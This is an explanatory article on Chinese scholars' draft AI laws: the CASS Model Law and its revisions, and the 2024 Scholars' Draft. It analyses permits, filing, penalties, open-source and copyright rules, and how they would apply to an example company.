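# Chinese scholars' draft AI laws: the CASS Model Law and the 2024 Scholars' Draft

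## Who wrote the drafts, and what became of the official AI law

China has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The state regulates the technology through narrower rules for particular online services and older laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, put a national AI law on its list of bills to prepare, and within a year two teams of legal scholars had published complete drafts of one. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing, issued a "Model Law" in August 2023 and has revised it three times. A separate group of seven scholars, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), issued the "Scholars' Draft" in March 2024. The government has still not published its own draft, so people trying to predict what a Chinese AI law might contain rely on the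 scholars' versions.

### A draft without legal force

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes laws in between. The State Council writes many of the bills. Academics sometimes publish their own draft of a law before an official one exists, under a label such as "expert suggestion draft". These drafts have no legal force. Legislators may copy an article, borrow an idea, or ignore the draft entirely, and they don't have to explain their decision to the scholars.

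DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published a set of expert comments on the first CASS draft in its *Forum* (2023). Graham Webster, who introduced the comments, wrote that some scholars' drafts feed directly into legislative work, while in other cases the process falters, as with the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main privacy statute.

Work on the personal data law began in 2003, when an office of the State Council commissioned CASS scholars to study the subject. Their leader, Zhou Hanhua, recounted the history in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). The team finished an experts' draft in 2005 and published its research in three volumes the following year. Zhou gave two reasons why the project then stalled. A government reorganisation in 2008 moved the work from the State Council office to a bureau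 inside a ministry, and the push behind it weakened. Cloud computing and big data had also only just emerged, so the misuse of personal data was not yet the problem it later became. By the time officials resumed the project in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that the 2005 draft no longer fitted, and little of it is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

The text's author, Zhou Hanhua, also took part in the second effort, but even then he did not get everything he wanted. Mingli Shi, another contributor to the forum, recalled that Zhou had argued for a new agency devoted to personal data. The 2021 law instead assigned coordination to the existing internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and supervision remained split among several ministries. The CASS team's Model Law similarly proposes a dedicated agency for AI, called the National AI Office.

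The 2005 draft also started from a stronger position than either AI draft because a government office had ordered it. The Model Law was published under the name of a CASS research project on AI ethics review, and the Scholars' Draft under the names of its seven authors.

### Two teams

Zhou Hui (a different Zhou) leads the CASS team. He was deputy director of the academy's Cyber and Information Law Research Office when version 1.0 came out, and the explanation published with that version already promised a version 2.0. The project has since grown, and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists thirty authors.

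The Scholars' Draft has seven authors from seven institutions. Six teach at universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The law firm Akin Gump was therefore slightly wrong to credit "seven law schools" in *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024). Zhang Linghan, the best known of the group abroad, was one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, according to the Global Times.

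| Date | Text | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Model Law 1.0 | CASS team |
| 7 September 2023 | Model Law 1.1 | CASS team |
| 16 March 2024 | Scholars' Draft | Zhang Linghan and six others |
| 16 April 2024 | Model Law 2.0 | CASS team |
| 2025 | Model Law 3.0 | CASS team |

Different groups wrote the Scholars' Draft and Model Law 2.0, whose dates appear in the middle of the table. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) records the release of Model Law 2.0 exactly one month after the Scholars' Draft. Model Law 2.0 revises the CASS team's own earlier work, which Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) had already described as open to further revision, while the Scholars' Draft is a rival proposal. A difference between Model Law 1.0 and 2.0 may therefore mean that the CASS team changed its mind, but a difference between the Model Law and the Scholars'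 Draft means only that two groups made different choices.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), whose names also appear in the author list of the CASS Model Law 3.0, call the Model Law "centralized" and "precautionary" and the Scholars' Draft flexible and tiered. Their description is fairly generous to a competing draft, but it is still one side's account.

### From "AI law" to "AI legislation"

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish an annual legislative plan that sorts projects by readiness. Bills due for submission or a reading that year come first. A preparatory list further down covers projects that officials should be working on but have not promised to finish.

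The AI law entered the State Council's 2023 legislative plan at the lower level, as a bill in preparation. The plan's annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists 17 bills for submission and then a long preparatory list, which includes a "draft AI law" (人工智能法草案) between a broadcasting law and a law on pharmacists. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023) dates the release to 6 June. The draft AI law stayed on the preparatory list in the 2024 plan, the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) reported. In an April 2024 note, Akin Gump told clients that the State Council would submit the draft for review that year, but a preparatory listing does not commit the State Council to doing so.

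The AI law was dropped in 2025. That year's annex, the State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), lists 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, including the broadcasting law. The pharmacists' law was also dropped, but it returned in 2026. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates the whole 2026 plan, and its lists of bills and regulations contain no AI law. In the preface, the State Council instead promises to speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence".

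The legislature's own plans are consistent with this. In the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025), AI appears only in the preparatory section, as one of several subjects for "legislative projects". The relevant bodies are to proceed with research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule a reading as circumstances allow. The same passage gives titles for other projects, such as a telecommunications law, but lists AI only as a topic. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) repeats the phrase about AI word for word.

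The official record names an AI law in 2023, as a bill for the State Council to prepare, and again in 2024, but only "AI legislation" in 2025 and 2026. How much this change matters is a matter of judgement, because "comprehensive legislation" could still mean either a single general law or a package of amendments and regulations. Ministers have continued to mention the subject, but cautiously. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) quotes the justice minister, He Rong, promising in March to accelerate *research* on AI legislation, and Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* quotes a vice-minister, Wu Zeng, using much the same wording at a press conference.

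In 2025, legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law to include a single article on AI. The new Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation, tighten ethical oversight, guard against risks and supervise security. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide, points out that the article creates no detailed duties for companies. In practice, it serves as a legal basis for later AI regulations.

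China is also legislating on AI sector by sector. In August 2026 the Standing Committee took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. In an interview published as China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), two legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University, defended passing targeted rules first and a national AI law "once the necessary conditions are in place". They argue that risks differ too much between industries for one general statute to be precise, and that courts, local lawmakers and pilot programmes can supply the experience a later law would need. Their case is reasonable, and it comes partly from the academy that produced the Model Law. Their priorities for the next three to five years include clearer responsibilities for developers, providers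 and users, which the Model Law and the Scholars' Draft already try to set out.

As of late 2026, no official draft of a domestic AI law has surfaced. People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Standing Committee ratified a treaty to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

### The filing rules already in force

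Chinese AI companies already face separate regulations on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters images, sound and text) and, since 15 August 2023, generative AI. Under the generative AI rules, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise the public must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote in the DigiChina forum that this algorithm registry and the security reviews already give regulators strong tools. Qiheng Chen, another contributor, considered it a weakness that the generative AI rules treat both the firm that builds a model and the firm that sells a product based on it as "service providers". Zhi and Dai would like the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment to move eventually from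 administrative regulation into higher-level law.

### Terms and translations

A *permit*, which some translators call a "license", is official approval that a company must obtain before it starts an activity. *Filing* (备案) is a lighter requirement, in which the company gives the authorities a set of information and receives a record number. Model Law 1.0 would require permits for AI on a government "negative list". An ordinary provider would instead file within ten working days after launching its service, and the authority would then have thirty working days to issue the number, so the public would be using the product before officials had reviewed the filing.

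A *developer* designs, trains or tests AI, and a *provider* offers AI products or services to others. A *foundation model* is trained on large amounts of data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Model Law 1.0 and the Scholars' Draft both place duties on the makers of foundation models, but their definitions don't include the term.

English readers mostly use a translation of Model Law 1.0 that Concordia AI organised and DigiChina published (*Translation*, 2023). For the Scholars' Draft, they mostly use a translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). CSET's introduction calls the text "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", so a hurried reader could mistake it for the official bill.

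Both sets of translators warn that 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". The Concordia AI team chose "security" for data, networks and social stability, "safety" for what AI researchers abroad call AI safety, and "safety/security" where it thought the drafters meant both. CSET's translator decided case by case. So when one English text has "safety/security evaluation" and the other has "security risk assessment", the difference in the first word may come from the translation.

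In the Concordia AI translation of Model Law 1.0, "developers" "refers only to" people and organisations that do research and development. In the Chinese, "only" (仅) modifies the activity, so the definition covers those who do *nothing but* research and development. Under a literal reading, a firm that trains a model and also sells it would be a provider and not a developer, and would escape the duties that the draft puts on developers of foundation models. The CASS team can hardly have intended that, and the sensible reading is that such a firm has the duties of both a developer and a provider.

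### A company to test the drafts on

Suppose a Chinese company with yearly revenue of RMB 2 billion (about $280 million) trains a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and sells access to it through an app. The company later releases the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run the model for free.

The company is a developer when it trains the model and also becomes a provider when it opens the app to customers. It is still a provider under Model Law 1.0 despite the free release, because the definition includes anyone who offers AI to the public, "regardless of whether it is for commercial purposes". The company's revenue matters because both Model Law 1.0 and the Scholars' Draft base their largest fines on a percentage of the previous year's turnover.

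## The first CASS draft of 2023: permits for AI on a negative list

Model Law 1.0 regulates AI mainly by requiring permits for AI on a negative list. The list and its permits take up ten of the 73 articles in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

### What would go on the list

Under Article 23, the proposed National AI Office would write and update the list. It would consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society. It would also consider how much harm could come to national security, the public interest, economic order or the rights of people and organisations if someone attacked, tampered with or destroyed the AI, or illegally obtained or used it. This second test is about interference and misuse, so it fits software that controls a power grid better than a hiring tool that works as designed but unfairly rejects women.

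Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS team, gave his reasons for using a list in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short essays by Chinese scholars on whether China needs an AI law. He was writing about version 2.0, which kept the list. He argued that AI changes quickly, and that if a law sorted it into risk levels by unclear criteria, companies would struggle to plan and would spend more on compliance. Wang Jun, another drafter, had made a similar case for the first version: "Clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment."

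This argument holds only once the list exists, and the draft gives no examples of what would be on it. In the DigiChina forum *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on exactly what regulators put on the list. He also found it unclear how the list would relate to the science ministry's existing ethics reviews. Mingli Shi pointed out that a long or vague list could hold back the technology, which the drafters wanted to avoid.

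The rules on timing add to the uncertainty. Article 73 requires the office to publish the first list at least six months before the law takes effect, so the office would have to start work before the law that provides for it is in force. For later revisions, the article requires only "timely" publication. A product could therefore be added to the list while a company is still developing it, and the draft has no transition period in which the company could continue the work while applying for a permit.

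A product on the negative list is legal if the company has a permit, but some readers have taken the list for a set of banned uses. Johanna Costigan, a writer who contributed to the forum, described it as covering firms and services that are "off-limits". Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, correctly told the same forum that the draft has no list of prohibited applications. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also describes the list as a permission system, but mentions only permission to deploy a model, whereas the draft requires permission to develop one too. The drafters are partly to blame for the confusion, because Article 59 also uses "negative list" for a list of foreign people and organisations whose AI activities in China the office may restrict or ban. The draft's bans on content, such as material inciting the overthrow of the state, are in Article 14 and apply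 to all AI.

Version 3.0 of the CASS Model Law still has a licensing system for high-risk uses, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The rival Scholars' Draft, by Zhang and colleagues, imposes extra duties but has no permit list.

### Getting and keeping a permit

A company would need the permit before starting research and development, and Article 24 also forbids it to offer the product without one. So the office could stop a language model on the negative list before anyone had trained it.

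The applicant must be a legal person established in China, and the person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. A foreign firm could therefore apply only through a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese citizen at its head, and an individual programmer could not apply at all. The other conditions in Article 25 concern the applicant's ability to manage risk:

- full-time specialists in quality, safety, human supervision and compliance
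- working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review
- technical measures that keep the AI "safe and controllable"
- an emergency plan that suits the risks
- suitable premises, equipment and funding

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* connects the conditions on human supervision and controllability to worries about losing control of advanced AI. It also notes that the drafters' accompanying statement mentions "emergent" properties, which are abilities that appear as models grow without anyone designing them. This is fairly weak evidence of what the drafters had in mind, and the newsletter says most of the draft's safety assessments are probably about more familiar problems such as cybersecurity, privacy and discrimination.

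Article 26 requires developers and providers alike to submit a security assessment report and a summary of logs from their technical safeguards. This requirement is harder to reconcile with a permit for research, because a developer that has not yet begun has no model to assess and no logs to summarise. Officials might accept plans instead, but the draft does not provide for that.

Once the office accepts an application, it has 10 working days for a preliminary check and may ask for missing documents. If the applicant does not supply them and has no good reason, the application lapses. The office must finish the full review within 45 days, though its head can extend this by 10 days. It must explain a refusal in writing. In the Chinese text, both periods start when the office accepts the application (受理), so the preliminary check happens within the 45 days and the longest review should take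 55. The English translation starts the first period on "receiving" the application, which makes the two look like separate stages. The draft does not specify what happens if the office misses its deadline.

Each permit would state how long it lasts and what it covers. The holder would have to apply again to go beyond that scope, or if a technical improvement, a new setting or a new group of users changes the risk. A developer that updates its chatbot every few weeks could find this rule more of a burden than the first application, because Article 29 does not specify how much the risk must change before a new application is required.

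The office may suspend a permit if the holder breaks the law and has a major security incident, several smaller ones or repeated penalties. It then sets a deadline for the holder to fix the problems. It may revoke the permit if the holder misses the deadline or has another incident or penalty after the suspension.

Filing is a much lighter requirement than a permit. After launching a product that is not on the negative list, the provider submits its contact details, the product's area of use, the types of algorithm and its own safety assessment. If the documents are complete, the authority must issue a number, and Article 45 gives it no power to refuse on safety grounds. Zhou Hui therefore describes permits as supervision in advance and filing as supervision after the fact.

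China's existing algorithm registry had 2,579 entries by August 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. Model Law 1.0 would probably lead to far more filings, because it would require every provider whose product is not on the negative list to file, regardless of the provider's size or how harmless the product is.

### Duties on and off the list

All developers and providers would have to test their AI for security risks before release and keep records good enough to trace the cause of an accident. They would have to manage risks, guard against harmful bias, and carry out the safety assessments and ethics reviews that other national rules require. Providers would have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If a product has a large effect on someone's rights or interests, the user could demand an explanation of how it reaches its decisions. Providers would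 also have to keep risk records for at least three years and audit their data, models and outputs at least once every two years.

Article 34 sets out how providers and developers would respond together to a security incident. The provider deals with the immediate problem, reports it to the authorities and normally tells users. It also informs the developer, which must immediately check whether the fault arose during development. If it did, the developer must warn every other provider that uses the model, and suspend or withdraw the product until the problem is solved. Qiheng Chen welcomed this division of responsibility. Most duties fall on the provider, but the developer must help with explanations and risk assessments, and cannot use a contract or trade secrets to avoid doing so.

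Developers of listed products must also run a quality management system and carry out safety assessments during development. Providers of these products must have technical documents that prove compliance, and under Article 50 they must make sure that people can intervene or take over at any time while the AI is running on its own.

Many of these duties resemble what companies already do under China's data laws. Dorwart thought firms could fit some of them into existing compliance programmes, such as impact assessments, training logs and privacy notices. He expected more trouble where the two sets of rules define roles differently. The personal data law divides responsibility between a company and the contractors that process data for it, and the draft's developers and providers don't match those categories. Companies would have to settle in their contracts who is liable for what. Overlapping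 filings and security assessments would add to the work, especially for international firms.

### Six duties for developers of foundation models

Article 43 applies to every developer of a foundation model, whether or not the model is on the list. The developer must:

1. run a security risk management system that prevents, monitors and deals with risks to national security, the public, individuals and the economy
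2. manage the model and its data under national rules
3. write fair rules for using the model, which set out what other developers and providers must do, and not abuse a dominant market position
4. help those other firms meet their own duties
5. stop serving firms that seriously break the law
6. set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a social responsibility report every year

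Concordia AI reports that the drafters added these duties because many other products depend on foundation models. Chen compared their developers to gatekeepers. The article seems to be based on Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which already requires large internet platforms to accept supervision by a body made up mainly of outside members, write fair platform rules, stop serving serious offenders and publish social responsibility reports.

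In the Chinese text, the developer publishes the yearly report, although Jason Zhou and his organisation's newsletter both describe it as the independent body's work. A company's report about itself is a weaker check than a report by outsiders, and the draft does not require the independent body to publish anything or give it power to halt development.

The draft does not define "foundation model" or set a minimum size, so a university laboratory that trains a small language model might have to set up the same kind of supervisory body as a large technology company.

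### A single regulator

The National AI Office would write rules, organise standards and audits, handle complaints, investigate violations and impose fines. It could also summon a company to a meeting after a safety incident or when it sees a significant risk, and require an outside compliance audit.

The drafters wanted to avoid what Chinese officials and scholars call "nine dragons governing water" (九龙治水), in which several agencies claim authority over the same subject. Given the experience with personal data, Shi doubted that creating an office would be enough. Shi thought the office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that the law would also have to limit the agencies that already have a stake in AI.

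The draft largely meets the first condition, since Article 51 and the chapter on penalties give the office such powers. It does little to meet the second, because Article 12 directs other departments to cooperate closely "based on their respective responsibilities" but leaves those responsibilities unchanged. Chen thought that nobody could define the new regulator's remit without first deciding which harms caused by AI cannot be dealt with under existing laws, and the draft does not settle that question.

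### Fines, compensation and leniency

For an ordinary breach, the office would begin with a warning and an order to correct the problem. It could also confiscate illegal gains and suspend the service. It could fine the company up to RMB 1 million only if the company refused to comply. In serious cases, the limit rises to RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the office could also fine the managers responsible between RMB 100,000 and RMB 1 million. Article 61 does not state whether the higher or the lower of the two company limits applies. The 4% limit is higher for companies with revenue above RMB 1.25 billion.

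Article 63 sets a separate penalty for working without a permit, which is an order to stop and a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue, with no fixed sum as an alternative. A start-up with no revenue in the previous year therefore could not be fined for developing listed AI illegally, although the office could still shut the project down.

This part of the draft also contains some cross-reference errors. Article 63 refers to a breach of Article 32, on the public's right to ask for clarification, instead of Article 24, which bans working without a permit. The general penalties in Article 61 cover Articles 34 to 51, so they omit the duty in Article 33 to test AI before release.

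Article 66 bases compensation on a form of presumed fault, under which the defendant must pay for harm unless it proves that it was not at fault. This would help an injured person who cannot find out what happened inside the company. But the article applies only where the developer or provider has also failed to meet its duties under the law, and it is unclear who has to prove that failure. If the injured person does, they lose much of this advantage. When many people suffer harm, public prosecutors and certain consumer organisations could sue on their behalf.

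Under Article 69, if an evaluation finds a company's compliance programme effective, the authorities treat its violation as minor and impose no administrative penalty, though the company could still have to compensate the people it harmed. Prosecutors in criminal cases may also take the evaluation into account and decide not to bring charges. The exemption from administrative penalties has no exception for serious violations, and the draft does not specify who carries out the evaluation or by what standard. The effect of the fines would depend heavily on those details. The office would also draw up a list of minor violations that it will not punish, and run a testing scheme (a "regulatory sandbox") in which participants could have reduced duties and liability.

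### The example company, listed and unlisted

Since the list is empty, the example company's language model could fall on either side of it.

| Stage | If the model is not on the list | If the model is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No approval | Permit, after a review of up to 55 days |
| Before launch | Security testing | Security testing, and a permit that covers public release |
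| After launch | Filing within 10 working days | Permit number shown on the product |
| New version | Updated filing if the filed details change | New application if the risk changes |
| In operation | Audit every two years | The same audit, and human takeover possible at any time |
| If the company skips the approval or filing | Order to correct, then a fine of up to RMB 1 million if it refuses; more in serious cases | Order to stop and a fine of up to RMB 80 million |

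The last figure is 4% of the company's yearly revenue of RMB 2 billion. Because the company develops a foundation model, it would have the six duties in Article 43 whether or not the model is on the negative list. These duties include outside supervision and a yearly public report.

The company would still have to meet every requirement if it released the weights for free, but some would become very hard to meet. Article 43 requires it to stop serving firms that seriously break the law, but it cannot take back a model those firms have already downloaded. It also may not know who all the providers are, which would make it hard to warn every one of them about a fault, as Article 34 requires.

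Chen criticised the draft for not treating open-source models separately. He wrote that their makers may be researchers who cannot afford ongoing compliance work, and that free models put competitive pressure on dominant firms that keep their best systems private. Article 16 encourages open-source platforms and communities but gives them no relief from the duties in the rest of the draft. Version 2.0 added some relief.

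## How CASS revised its draft in 2024 and 2025

The CASS team kept the negative list in every version of its Model Law. The revisions added rules on open-source AI and copyright, financial incentives for companies, and several new duties. They don't seem to have made permits easier to get.

### When the versions came out

Version 1.1 came out about three weeks after version 1.0 and looks like a minor update. Akin Gump describes it as dealing with safety and the division of duties and liability, which were already the main subjects of version 1.0.

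Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024. Its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

Version 3.0 was formally released on 29 March 2025 at a forum on AI and the rule of law, according to a Legal Daily article carried by Huanqiu. Concordia AI gives the same date, and the news service MLex was covering the draft by 3 April. The English translation that Zhou and colleagues put on Zenodo, an online research archive, is dated 28 June 2025. The Zenodo record describes version 3.0 as the "second iteration" of the law, probably because the drafters reused wording from their abstract for *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024).

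Most summaries of the revisions list what the team added and rarely mention articles it deleted or reworded, so a rule's absence from them is only weak evidence that the rule stayed the same. Saad Siddiqui compared versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 more closely. Ding (2024) featured that comparison in *Expert Draft AI Law Changelog*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese writing on AI.

### The negative list and permits

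Article 23 of version 1.0, in DigiChina's translation, requires permits for AI on the list and filing for the rest, and versions 2.0 and 3.0 keep this division. Akin Gump credits version 2.0 with separating the two clearly, so that excessive compliance burdens don't unsettle the industry's plans. The drafters may have improved the wording, but the division was not a new concession to business.

None of these summaries mentions changes to the criteria for the list, the requirement for a permit before research begins, the length of the review, the filing deadline or the maximum fines. The drafters and the press would probably have mentioned dropping the research permit, since both stressed the benefits to industry and this would have been the largest concession in the series. They could easily have passed over a smaller change, such as a longer deadline or a lower fine.

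The duties of foundation model developers probably changed. *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that the CASS draft and the Scholars' Draft both have special requirements for AI systems above a certain size. Version 1.0 has no size threshold, so the remark most likely refers to version 2.0. A threshold would help small developers such as university laboratories, but which firms it would spare depends on how the law measures size, for example by the computing power used in training or by the number of users.

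### Open source and intellectual property in version 2.0

The speaker also said that both teams' drafts list exemptions for open-source AI. Version 1.0 has none, an omission Qiheng Chen had criticised. These exemptions are probably the most important change in version 2.0 for companies that give their models away.

The press paid more attention to other measures. In Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), Liu Gang, chief economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, praised version 2.0 for proposing open-source communities and guidelines for companies. Article 16 of version 1.0 already encourages such communities, but the guidelines seem to be new.

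On intellectual property, version 1.0 requires companies to respect existing rights and has the state "explore" rules suited to AI. Version 2.0 is more detailed and, according to Global Times, covers the handling of training data and personal information during development, the protection of AI-generated output, and the identification of infringement. These topics raise separate questions, such as whether a developer may copy a novel to train a model, whether a competitor may copy an image that a designer generated with the model, and how a court should decide when that image is too close to someone else's work.

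Liu thought that version 2.0 made the legal limits on AI business clearer and so easier for companies to follow. That may well be true, though clear limits can also be strict.

### A tax benefit and more duties

Wang and colleagues see the move from version 1.0 to 2.0 as a turn to "pro-innovation incentives". Of the four additions they mention, only the tax benefits to encourage investment in AI safety are an incentive. The other three are an AI ethics expert committee, duties for state bodies, and duties for platform operators.

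The committee would give guidance on ethical questions. The duties for state bodies add to version 1.0, which treated government mainly as a supporter and regulator of AI. Its Article 22 encourages public agencies to try AI and buy safe products, and Article 70 provides for punishing officials who neglect their responsibilities under the law.

Version 1.0 was unclear about how it treated platform operators. A website that hosts other firms' models might have counted as a provider, because the draft defined providers to include those who give "relevant technical support" for AI services. But many of a provider's duties, such as explaining how a product reaches its decisions, made little sense for a company that only hosts the product. Separate duties could suit platforms better, but could also add to the total burden.

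With the tax benefit, the state would bear part of the cost of companies' safety work by collecting less tax. Companies would still have to do the same amount of work, including testing their models and keeping risk records. Article 21 of Version 1.0 promotes public investment funds and private capital for the AI industry in general, but has no tax benefit for safety.

### Copyright in version 3.0

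Article 21 of version 3.0 would let developers train open-source models on online material, even if it is under copyright, unless the creator opts out. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes this as a fair-use rule, which lets people use a work without asking its owner. Creators who object would have to learn of the training and opt out in time, whereas without the rule a developer may have to find the owners of millions of texts and images and get their consent.

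Concordia AI mentions the permission only for open-source training, so the rule also gives companies a reason to publish their models. A company that keeps its model private would have to rely on other law.

Article 81 creates a *safe harbour* for copyright, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Chinese law already has one for websites, which can avoid paying damages for material their users upload if they remove it after a complaint. Liability is harder to assign when a chatbot prints a long passage from a novel, because the cause may lie in the training data, the user's request, or the provider's failure to install a filter. Zhou and colleagues give this kind of uncertainty as a reason for the safe harbour, which they say should "balance innovation with accountability".

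The scope of the protection is less clear. Concordia AI describes it as protection from copyright claims, MLex writes of "infringement liability", and the drafters' own abstract refers broadly to generative AI liability. Translation may explain part of the difference, because the Chinese term 侵权 covers both copyright infringement and civil wrongs such as defamation. If the protection is limited to copyright, someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime could still sue as before. A broader safe harbour might protect the provider from that claim too, and so weaken the presumed-fault rule in version 1.0. The copyright-only reading is more likely, because Concordia AI's account is the most detailed of the three.

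Sources also differ on whether the safe harbour was new. The drafters write that version 3.0 "introduces" it, while MLex writes that version 3.0 would "enhance" one. MLex may have meant an earlier CASS provision or the existing rule for websites.

### Whistleblowers and other additions in version 3.0

Article 70 protects people who report serious potential harms, security risks or violations of the law, such as deliberately falsifying a security assessment. Developers, providers and users of AI would have to set up internal reporting channels, and the central government departments in charge of AI would have to open their own. The article bans retaliation and sets penalties for it.

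This protection matters because the Model Law relies heavily on companies' reports about themselves. An official may be unable to tell that a report is false, but an engineer who ran the tests would know. Version 1.0 lets anyone report illegal work on listed AI, but it doesn't protect employees from being fired for doing so.

Concordia AI considers this the most notable governance improvement in version 3.0 and notes that it resembles proposals in draft California legislation. The table compares the articles Concordia AI describes with the closest provisions of version 1.0.

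| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted work | General duty to respect intellectual property (Article 14) | Permission for open-source models, with an opt-out for creators (Article 21) |
| Copyright claims | No special rule | Safe harbour under certain conditions (Article 81) |
| Reports of wrongdoing | Public right to report illegal work on listed AI (Article 31) | Reporting channels and a ban on retaliation (Article 70) |
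| Ethics review | Review where other national rules require it (Article 40) | Review mechanisms in public bodies that develop, provide or use AI (Article 49) |
| Outdated rules | Regular updates of the negative list (Article 23) | Government review of existing AI rules (Article 24) |
| AI on users' own devices | Part of the definition of AI (Article 71) | Extra transparency and security duties (Article 62) |

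The review in Article 24 could make the law stricter or more lenient, because the government would have to change or abolish rules that hold back innovation or compromise safety.

Version 3.0 would also help small and medium-sized firms through tax incentives, outside evaluation services and support for open source. For example, it encourages independent organisations to carry out the required ethics reviews for small firms that have no committee of their own, so these firms would not have to employ one.

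### How far the revisions favoured innovation

The open-source exemptions, the permission to train on copyrighted work and the safe harbour reduce what companies must do or might have to pay, which supports the view that the CASS team became friendlier to industry. The changes mostly help companies that publish their models or face copyright claims, and do little for a company that needs a permit and keeps its model private.

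The tax benefits and the help for small firms are subsidies that leave the existing duties in place. Version 1.0 already had a chapter on state support for computing power, data, training and investment, so promoting the industry was an aim before 2024. Both revisions also added duties, including those for platforms in version 2.0 and the whistleblower channels in version 3.0.

The drafters' stated reasons are mixed too. Zhou Hui defended the negative list in his 2024 essay partly by arguing that it would keep compliance costs down. In the abstract for version 3.0, the team appeals to fairness, connecting whistleblower protection and users' rights with "procedural justice and distributive equity". Concordia AI found that version 3.0 did not significantly refine the earlier safety proposals, and suggested that the drafters may have thought them sufficient. That explanation is plausible, and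 it fits the survival of the permit system better than a general turn toward innovation does.

### The example company under versions 2.0 and 3.0

Before training its language model, the example company would probably be in the same position as under version 1.0. It might get a tax benefit for its spending on safety. Its revenue of RMB 2 billion would probably make it too large for the help version 3.0 gives small firms.

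The revisions matter more when the company releases the model's weights for free. Version 1.0 would leave it with duties it could hardly carry out, such as warning every firm that uses the model about a fault. An open-source exemption could remove those duties, or it could leave them in place and just reduce the penalties and damages for failing to meet them. Only the first kind would let the company stop trying to trace the firms that use its model. In either case, the company would probably keep its duties for the paid app, because the app remains a commercial service under its control.

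Exempting open-source models from permits as well would create a serious loophole. A company with a model on the negative list could avoid review by promising to publish the weights, and anyone could then download a model that officials considered risky enough to require a permit. Nothing in the accounts of versions 2.0 and 3.0 suggests that either version includes this exemption.

Under version 3.0, the company would also have to work out whether it may use the copyright rule in Article 21. That article covers the training of open-source models, but the company trained its model for a paid service and published the weights only later. If a later release were enough, a company could train on copyrighted books, sell access for a year, and publish the weights only when an author sued. A sensible rule would require a company to commit to the release before training. The company also published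 only the weights, and some definitions of open source require the code and information about the training data too. Whether weights alone are enough would depend on version 3.0's own definition of open-source AI.

The safe harbour could protect the company if its app reproduced part of a song. Another firm that built its own chatbot on the free weights would be the provider of that service and would have to meet the conditions itself. The opt-out would be of little use to a songwriter who learned about the training only after the release, because the company could leave the song out of its next model but could not remove it from the copies people had already downloaded.

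## The 2024 Scholars' Draft: duties for critical AI without a negative list

The Scholars' Draft has 96 articles and no negative list. Under Article 49, a company would need a permit only where a law or administrative regulation requires one, so it could train and release most AI without asking officials first. Zhang and colleagues instead put extra duties on a class they call *critical AI*.

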